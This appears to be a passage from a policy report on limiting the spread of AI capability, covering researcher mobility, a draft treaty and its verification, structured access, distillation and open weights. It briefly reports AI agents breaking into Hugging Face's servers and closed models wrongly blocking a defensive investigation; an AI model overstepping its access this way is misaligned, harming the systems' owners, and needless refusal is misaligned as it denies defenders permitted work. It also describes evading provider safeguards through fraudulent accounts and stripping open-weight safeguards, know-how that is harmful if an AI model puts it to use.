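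| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models contain 2,708 names, and some companies publish no list |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Ten companies employ 896,000 people between them |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has 8 million users, and the world has about 47 million professional software developers |

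None of these figures measures skill directly. Most people at a company like Samsung have nothing to do with AI chips, and a contributor list omits people who have since left. The right figure also depends on what a government wants to prevent. It might need to watch a few thousand people to stop anyone from repeating a frontier training run, and it would have to include academics as well to stop the discovery of new training methods. Even the figure in the last row may be too small for preventing misuse of an open-weight model, because running a model takes much less knowledge than building one.

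### Rules based on nationality

Many of these researchers work outside the country where they grew up. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of top-tier AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad, and add that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a rule like the June 2026 order, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, denies most of the laboratories' engineers access to their own products.

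The figures don't fully support that conclusion, since some people born or trained abroad have become American citizens. But a laboratory that had to exclude even a third of its engineers would struggle to keep working. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak. Deemed-export rules generally don't apply to permanent residents, and the engineer in the best-known recent AI theft case became a permanent resident the year before he began copying files.

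### Prosecution for theft

That engineer, Linwei Ding, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. According to prosecutors cited in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 until May 2023 and downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left the company.

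Ding had meanwhile founded a start-up in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated for the start-up, which promised investors "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform". Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting the start-up, he had an intern use his Google badge so that Ding would appear to be at the office.

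A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires a connection to a foreign state.

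The theft convictions stood, each carrying a maximum of ten years. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort". Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the restitution at nearly $190,000. The government then sanctioned companies connected to Ding, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing.

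Prosecution came too late to keep the files inside Google, because Ding had copied them over the course of a year, but it may have kept them from going further. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The case may also deter other employees, but nobody can count the thefts it prevents, and some may think a successful start-up is worth risking a year in prison.

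Trade-secret law also covers only part of what Ding offered. The files were Google's property, but much of the experience he advertised was his own, and he could legally have left with it. A company can sue to recover files or stop a former employee from disclosing particular secrets, but only if it learns of the disclosure and the person or the new employer is within reach of a court.

### Limits on changing jobs and entering a country

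A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for a fixed period, often a year, without the employer having to prove theft. The delay can be valuable where training methods change within months. But California law makes nearly all such agreements unenforceable, and much frontier knowledge is concentrated there, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

Noncompete agreements reduce movement between employers where courts enforce them. Michigan began to allow enforcement in 1985, apparently by accident, and in 2009 Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. The drop was largest among people with narrow technical specialities, which many AI researchers have. The study measured job changes but not leaks. Noncompetes also keep people from founding competitors or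 moving to a company with better safety practices.

Visa screening acts earlier, by keeping people out of a country before they can learn anything there. In 2020, for example, the United States barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's military. Such a rule relies on affiliations that are already suspicious, so it could hardly have stopped Ding, who arrived in 2010 to study for a master's degree and began copying files twelve years later. A government can count the people it refuses, but it can't tell from that count whether any of them would have taken secrets home. People who stay away may also build expertise in another country, where the first government has less influence over them.

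### China's travel approvals

China has tried to keep its researchers from leaving. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval to travel abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, officials choose people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer.

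The restrictions have since gained a firmer legal basis. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short holidays, and that the list of people affected will grow, according to 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026).

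These measures can prevent a researcher from moving to a foreign laboratory, which is the most complete way to transfer tacit knowledge, and make it harder for foreign colleagues to learn from a researcher in person. They have less effect on explicit knowledge, much of which DeepSeek has already published. Officials may believe that unpublished skill matters more than the papers, or they may simply want to keep scarce staff working in China, an aim that has little to do with preventing dangerous use.

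Restricting travel keeps current experts in the country but may reduce the supply of future ones, though nobody has yet published a measurement of the effect. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*) that China had done well at bringing talent home in recent years, but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys". Researchers abroad may therefore decide not to return. Bloomberg's report likewise suggests that ambitious engineers in China may leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be stopped.

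### Civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their pay and status. Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them, so they offered the scientists other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which grew out of a wider American programme to secure Soviet weapons. The center funded peaceful research by former weapons scientists and put them in touch with colleagues abroad.

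The best evidence that Western grants had an effect comes from a survey of about 600 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the survey recorded intentions, not actual moves, and scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully allow for.

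Unlike prohibition, payment gives scientists a reason to cooperate and stay in contact with their funders. It would cost much more in AI than it did with Soviet scientists, who accepted modest grants because their alternatives were poor. Walsh notes that American technology companies offer some AI researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The difference would shrink if governments banned frontier research, since many specialists would lose their jobs at once. Scher and colleagues suggest payments alongside penalties in that case.

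### A treaty against some AI research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

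Scher and colleagues add a ban on research because better methods would gradually make the limits on computing ineffective. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without asking permission. A sudden advance could have the same effect with less warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

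The restricted subjects are better AI chips, methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and techniques that would undermine inspection, such as ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Some of this research could continue under supervision. The rest would be illegal, and governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

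The boundary would be hard to draw. A more efficient way to train a medical model may work just as well on a general-purpose one, and its inventor may not know this in advance. The agreement would give an international technical body the power to interpret and change the categories. This would let the rules keep up with the science, but a researcher's project could be lawful when it began and restricted before it was finished.

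### Scher's 28 ways to check compliance

Each government would want evidence that the others were obeying the ban. In 2026, Scher catalogued 28 possible mechanisms, of which a few, such as educating researchers about the rules, support compliance without checking it. He sorted them by target:

| Target | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers |
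| Declared organisations | 12 | AI systems that read a company's code and flag forbidden research |
| Declared chips | 5 | Inspection of training code for new methods |
| Spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Limits on training models that could do AI research themselves |

Whistleblower rewards already have a working model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Code review by AI would build on tools that companies already use to find bugs. It could report that a program contains a new training algorithm without revealing the program to a foreign inspector.

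Inspectors could check the code of large training runs to catch people who develop a method in secret and then need a big computer to exploit it. Finding an unapproved method would show that forbidden research had taken place somewhere. Limiting models' ability to do AI research might involve keeping computer code below 5 per cent of a model's training data, so that it never became a good programmer. Leading companies already have models that do a growing share of their research, so existing models would have to be restricted too.

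#### A secret state project

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A government can vet its staff, isolate them and hide the project inside a military budget. Intelligence agencies have found secret weapons programmes before, but AI research leaves fewer physical traces, mainly chips and the buildings that hold them.

Whistleblowers are more promising if the project is large. If each member of staff independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 95 per cent with 300 staff, but about 18 per cent with 20. The true figures would probably be lower, because a government would choose loyal people and punish disclosure severely. The draft agreement offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, but a family that needs official permission to travel could find it hard to accept.

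The agreement also provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours. These need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the inspected state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. The United States and China would therefore rely heavily on their own intelligence services, as they do now.

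#### A declared company

Verification is much easier at a company whose location, staff and business are known. Inspectors could work there permanently, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could compare the company's records with its products and ask employees from different divisions to sign statements that no forbidden research was taking place. A company that wants to keep selling its existing models also has a lot to lose.

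Inspectors would still need to know that the company submitted all its code for review and that nobody tricked the AI reviewer. They would also see trade secrets, which a rival government might want. None of these checks covers an employee who tests an idea at home on a private computer.

#### A lone academic

Under the draft agreement, an academic could own eight H100s, because the limit is 16. Inspectors could not reliably find a cluster that small, so control would depend on the academic's willingness to obey and on the universities and funders who could refuse support.

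Making the research illegal might be enough to deter most people. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Someone who broke the ban on principle would probably want to publish, which would reveal the offence but also release the method. A secret state project could then test the idea at scale without having had to discover it. An academic working alone is a modest danger, but a greater one if a better-equipped group reads the work.

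### How much computing a new idea needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence of how much such an academic could discover. It examines 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the hardware and total operations used in the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more total operations than were used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

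Barnett concludes that limits on computing would not by themselves dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. He adds that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, whose existing hardware is probably sufficient. The transformer's inventors, for example, used eight older chips whose combined capacity was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

The estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he missed failed attempts and the later work that showed a method was still useful in large models. He also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with fewer chips might have designed experiments that needed less computation. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the total required has grown by a factor of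 about 2.5 a year. If hardware needs kept growing as they had, the typical innovation in 2028 would require around 1,000 H100s, which are far harder to hide than eight.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present contrary evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They asked how much computation a new method saves at different scales. If an old method needs C operations to reach a certain performance and a new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A student and a large company benefit equally if f(C) is constant, but the company benefits more if f(C) grows with C.

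Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the computation, and the saving did not appear to grow with scale. The transformer, by contrast, needed about an eighth as much computation as the design it replaced to reach one level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain.

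Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose value depended on scale, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. It multiplied the gain by about 3.7. Together the two changes gave a gain of about 1,309 times, out of an estimated total of 3,360. Because gains multiply, they compared logarithms. Log 1,309 divided by log 3,360 is 0.88, so the two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct. Small developers had total gains of under 100 times.

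This suggests that limits on chips would slow the discovery of methods as well as their use, because a researcher with a small computer might not recognise an important idea. A government could then concentrate on a few large facilities and leave most individual researchers alone. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 rests on a long extrapolation. Even at the smaller scale, the transformer was about eight times as efficient, which an academic working alone would notice.

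The two studies are compatible if inventing a method often takes little compute but proving its full value takes a lot. An academic could then invent a method as important as the transformer without knowing how good it was, and only a group with many more chips could find out. This supports Scher's proposal to inspect large training runs for unfamiliar methods, but such inspections do not help against a government with a large hidden data centre.

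Past discoveries may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find under strict limits on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers were building ever larger models. Barnett expects that scarcity would turn researchers towards methods for small computers. A treaty that capped training would give them a reason to look for such methods, so limits on chips might hold back discovery less than the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply.

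### Privacy, scientific freedom and automated research

Monitoring would affect many people who had done nothing wrong. Barnett and colleagues list tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers as possible measures for a halt. Suppose inspectors screened the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences, of whom 50 were breaking the rules. A test that caught 90 per cent of offenders and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else would identify 45 offenders and about 3,500 innocent people. Lie detectors, which Scher lists as a possible aid, have not been shown to screen people reliably.

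Scher acknowledges that a government could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers less intrusive methods, such as protected channels for whistleblowers and automated reviews that alert a person only to likely violations. With automated review, officials read fewer private documents, but researchers still have to let software scan all of them. Monitoring a shorter list of people would reduce the intrusion more reliably, but it would miss anyone not on the list.

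The loss of scientific freedom would be harder to confine. Barnett's 36 innovations include general tools, such as a widely used procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, that are equally useful in medicine and climate science. A ban broad enough to stop the next such tool would slow those fields too. It would also have to restrict teaching and publication, which American courts would examine closely. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. A reader who considers that unlikely has much less reason to accept the restrictions.

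Automation may make controls on people less useful. As long as the research requires human experts, a secret project has to recruit from a limited group, and any recruit might talk. If AI systems can do the research, the project mainly needs chips and a copy of a capable model. A government could then run it with a handful of trusted staff, so employment records would reveal little and travel bans would have little effect. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this shift has already begun.

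One advantage of this change, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person. But AI systems are easy to copy, and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware, where no provider monitors them.

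## What does restricting access to AI models achieve?

A company that hosts its model can let people use it without giving them the weights, which they could copy. Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement "structured access" and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The provider checks who its users are, monitors what they do and can withdraw the service.

Some of these measures are use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what purpose. A developer can build them into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, or apply them through procedures such as vetting customers. Shevlane adds that a developer must also stop users from modifying or reproducing the model, because vetting every customer achieves little if one of them can pass on a copy.

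Publishing a model with something left out does not have the same effect as restricting access to it. Shevlane argues that people given practical know-how either know too little to make the technology work or know enough to use it for anything. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate replies unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model.

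Hosting a model also lets the provider detect and respond to misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts, and strengthened its safeguards. But monitoring works only if the provider can recognise misuse, which is difficult when a dangerous request looks like ordinary research.

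One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or other outside bodies could decide who gets access. In 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first users of one powerful model, while the US government had a say in who could use one of OpenAI's.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The company said AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos Preview to organisations responsible for widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands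 its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, nearly 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

Anthropic vetted the partners and gave them access for defensive work. Its software monitored them for misuse but did not block their requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a digest of the model's safety documentation. Blocking requests could have hindered defensive work, because a defender may need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. The restriction therefore relied mainly on choosing trustworthy partners.

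Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that by launch day Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* mentions hundreds in the Firefox browser and decades-old ones in the operating system OpenBSD and the video-processing program FFmpeg. These findings show what the model could do, but each flaw remains a danger until someone writes a fix and users install it.

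The partners' head start was short, because Anthropic released the related Fable 5 to the public in June. The R Street Institute, which favours open models, argues that the restriction did not last long. It asks whether limiting access to one provider's model controls a capability, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to find another way to get it.

The more powerful Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Foreign organisations benefit when an approved institution fixes a flaw in widely used software such as Firefox, but much less when the flaw is in a program that only a foreign hospital or bank runs.

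### The first release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, OpenAI previewed three versions of GPT-5.6, of which Sol was the most capable. At the government's request, it offered them first to a small group of "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026) reports instead that the government selected the users. It adds that approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

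Who chose the partners matters for accountability. If OpenAI chose them and only informed the government, an excluded company could complain to OpenAI. If officials chose them, the decision was in effect a licence, but without the published rules that usually accompany one. In either case, an excluded company cannot work out from the phrase "trusted partner" what it would have to change to qualify.

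The preview also had a different purpose from Glasswing. OpenAI said it wanted more time to test the models and coordinate with the government while it improved the models' safety. The number of flaws partners fixed is therefore a poor measure of the preview's success. A better measure would be the number of safeguard weaknesses OpenAI found and corrected before the wider release it planned for the following weeks.

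### How capability leaves a hosted model

A provider can lose control of a hosted model's abilities through theft of the weights, through distillation or through resale of access.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Nothing about the stolen copy |
| Distillation | Abilities that show in the answers collected | Block further questions, but not use of the new model |
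| Resale of access | Use of the model under someone else's account | Close the account and end the use |

Theft of a model does the most damage because it removes every control on the model's use at once. Shevlane therefore counts strong cybersecurity among the basic requirements of structured access.

Resellers buy or create accounts and sell access to people the provider would turn away. This defeats identity checks, but the provider still receives every query and can look for suspicious patterns. Resale can also supply the model outputs used for distillation, as in the largest case a developer has described in detail.

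### Anthropic's account of distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said the three had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1 per cent. All the campaigns targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

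The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, so many would not have stood out individually. They were detected because they were coordinated, with large numbers of them sending similar questions about the same few abilities. Closing them only partly solved the problem, because the resellers replaced each banned account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

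Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records. It also had a commercial interest, since the accused firms sell cheaper rivals to Claude. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), several large American technology companies later that year rejected the charge that Moonshot had based its Kimi model on stolen material.

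The dispute is partly about what counts as wrongdoing. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long-running debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins. Anthropic's strongest complaint is that customers used false accounts and broke its terms of service, which would be objectionable whatever they did with the answers.

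#### What distillation transfers

Distillation transfers what a model shows in its answers. A student model trained on thousands of good solutions to programming problems can learn to write similar ones, and it can also learn some step-by-step reasoning if the answers include it. This saves the student's developer the time and money of producing such examples.

A company that uses distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers, does not receive the original model's weights, its training data or its developer's methods. Its model also does not acquire abilities that the company's questions never brought out. The company still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. A company that relies entirely on distillation will therefore find it hard to overtake its source, though it can pull ahead in some areas by combining the answers with its own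 research.

Anthropic warns that models distilled from its own are unlikely to keep the safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because someone collecting answers about programming has little reason to collect refusals. But the developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards. Anthropic's evidence is about coding and reasoning rather than biology, so it supports the worry about cyberattacks more directly than the one about biological weapons.

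Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's own computers produce the answers and the other developer needs chips only to train on them. Chip controls can limit how much a developer does with the answers, but they don't prevent it from collecting them. Anthropic's claim that the Chinese models depend "in significant part" on American ones also remains hard to check, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved those models.

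#### The American response

The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that topped a widely watched coding leaderboard. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. According to Tech Policy Press, other officials suggested export controls and further restrictions on Chinese open models.

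In August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for restrictions on Chinese open models (CNAS 2026). It said that the Chinese military's use of these models threatened Americans and that their popularity with American companies was displacing domestic developers of open models. A ban on using them in the United States would address the displacement but not the military threat. As Anthropic pointed out in its statement on open weights, the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese military.

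By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that combined bans on government purchases, support for American open models and technical defences by the companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation records in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning. It did so after reporting more industrial-scale attempts, which suggests the measures it announced in February had not ended the problem.

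### Why a release of weights is final

A company can withdraw a model it hosts with a single decision. To withdraw an open-weight model, a developer would have to find everyone with a copy and persuade them all to delete it. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, according to National Law Review. Developers have also built many other models on Qwen, so deleting the originals would not be enough.

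Developers cannot reliably predict how people will use a model. Shevlane points out that a technology's effects depend on things that change after its release, such as the tools people combine it with and how many people want to misuse it. A model that seems harmless today could become dangerous next year if someone connects it to better software. The provider of a hosted model can then withdraw the dangerous ability, but the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate the problem before releasing the weights.

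Safeguards do not solve this, because users can remove them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers open a model further only as they demonstrate that it is safe. The order matters because a developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but cannot recall weights once they are published. Moonshot followed this order with Kimi K3, launching it on 16 July and promising the weights by 27 July, though eleven days is little time to discover unexpected dangers. A tiered system also depends on good tests. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable measures of dangerous abilities, some judgements may be wrong, and that an open model wrongly judged safe spreads worldwide.

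### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights answer that restrictions are dangerous too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from technology companies dated 24 July, compares open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Anyone could study and improve that software, and the signatories expect similar benefits from open models. More than 70 companies signed, by CBS News' count, including Google and Nvidia.

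One benefit of releasing a model's weights is independent scrutiny. A company can let outside researchers test a hosted model, as Shevlane recommends, but it then decides which researchers and tests to allow. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine an open-weight model without permission and publish the results, even if they embarrass its developer.

Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to a provider. The same privacy protects someone planning an attack, so more of it means less monitoring for misuse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is more plausible for the security of the hospital's data than for misuse by the person running the model.

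The economic argument is about price and dependence. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers can also keep using the model even if its developer or a government objects. Many saw why this matters in June, when the Commerce Department's order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline worldwide. At a summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would harm both the economies that relied on American AI and the companies that supplied it.

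The most important security argument for open models is that they help people defend themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate using leading closed models. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A programme like Glasswing could have given its staff a less restricted model, but only if Hugging Face had joined beforehand. Small organisations that no provider has thought to approve are the most likely to need an open model in an emergency.

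Developers can provide these benefits without publishing every model immediately. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American companies some protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. In return, the companies would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would preserve much of the economic benefit, but defenders without access to the newest hosted models would have to wait for the next scheduled release.

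### Khawam's chokepoints

According to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, Khawam argues that export controls on model weights face legal and practical obstacles, but that controls can still reduce the risks if they target the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. Nobody can recall published weights, but governments can still restrict computing power and these services after a model's release.

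The hardware needed to run the largest models gives his view some support. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes up only half a byte, the weights fill about 1,400 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80. Loading the whole model into memory would take at least 18 of these chips, which would cost more than half a million dollars at 2025 prices. Few individuals own that much hardware, but many could rent it, and governments can require rental companies to check their customers.

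This chokepoint is weaker for smaller models, which can run on a single chip or a good personal computer. Users can also run a large model slowly with cheaper memory, or access it through one of the many companies that host it. A US rule may not reach hosts abroad. Controls on customisation would hinder customers who need help adapting a model, but a skilled engineer could do the work alone.

Limiting access to computing power is a more promising way to slow the development of new models. CNAS notes that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. If the rule leaves Chinese developers with less computing power, it could delay future open-weight models, but people who already have Kimi K3 could keep using it.

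### What one country can close

China's government has more direct power over many of the leading open-weight models because their developers are Chinese. CNAS cites a Reuters report that in July 2026 the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, with options that included preventing their public release. Days later, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source but also called for strong security measures. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

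Beijing has good reasons to keep some models open. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that openness helps make up for China's shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers a model to design for. They expect a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

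In October, China drafted export controls that would require licences for open releases but grant them automatically. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models and considers what this would mean for countries that want to control their own AI. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* emphasises the leverage Beijing would gain. The draft would require a licence for model weights, which would make foreign users independent, but not for hosted access, which keeps them dependent on a Chinese provider. Almost nothing would change at first, but Beijing could later slow or stop the licences.

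If China banned the release of open weights, its companies would stop publishing new ones, and foreign users would have to rely on versions they already had. Those versions would keep working, unlike Fable 5 in June, but would gradually fall behind newer models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the controls could make Indian businesses uncertain about future releases. Foreign users would depend on China to some extent even without a ban. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives the weights away and then sells the technology around them, as Huawei did with telephone networks.

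But Beijing could not stop a developer in another country from publishing a model with similar abilities, and Washington has the same problem. While Fable 5 was offline in June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. American government evaluators called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. An essay in Lawfare cites the events of those weeks as evidence that denying access to rivals does not keep the United States ahead. They support that claim but don't prove it, because Z.ai had presumably planned its release before the American order.

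Just Security argues that an American ban on open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress, and would lead universities, start-ups and governments that cannot afford their own frontier models to build on Chinese ones. The reverse would happen if China stopped publishing its models and American companies filled the gap. One country's restriction can therefore keep a capability from spreading only until a developer elsewhere publishes a comparable model.

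## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of models, datasets and specialised tools?

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but its developer can decide what the model learns before release. If the model never learned about dangerous viruses, people who want that knowledge from it have to teach it, which takes suitable data, computing power and some skill. Researchers have measured how much work this takes for several kinds of model, and in some cases it takes very little.

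### How filtering works

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes an enormous collection of text. Filtering removes hazardous documents from that collection beforehand. The developer trains a classifier, a small program that estimates how likely a document is to concern the hazardous subject, and discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold. The developer then trains the model on the remaining documents and tests its hazardous and ordinary knowledge. The developer also needs to compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained on the full collection to find out what the filter changed.

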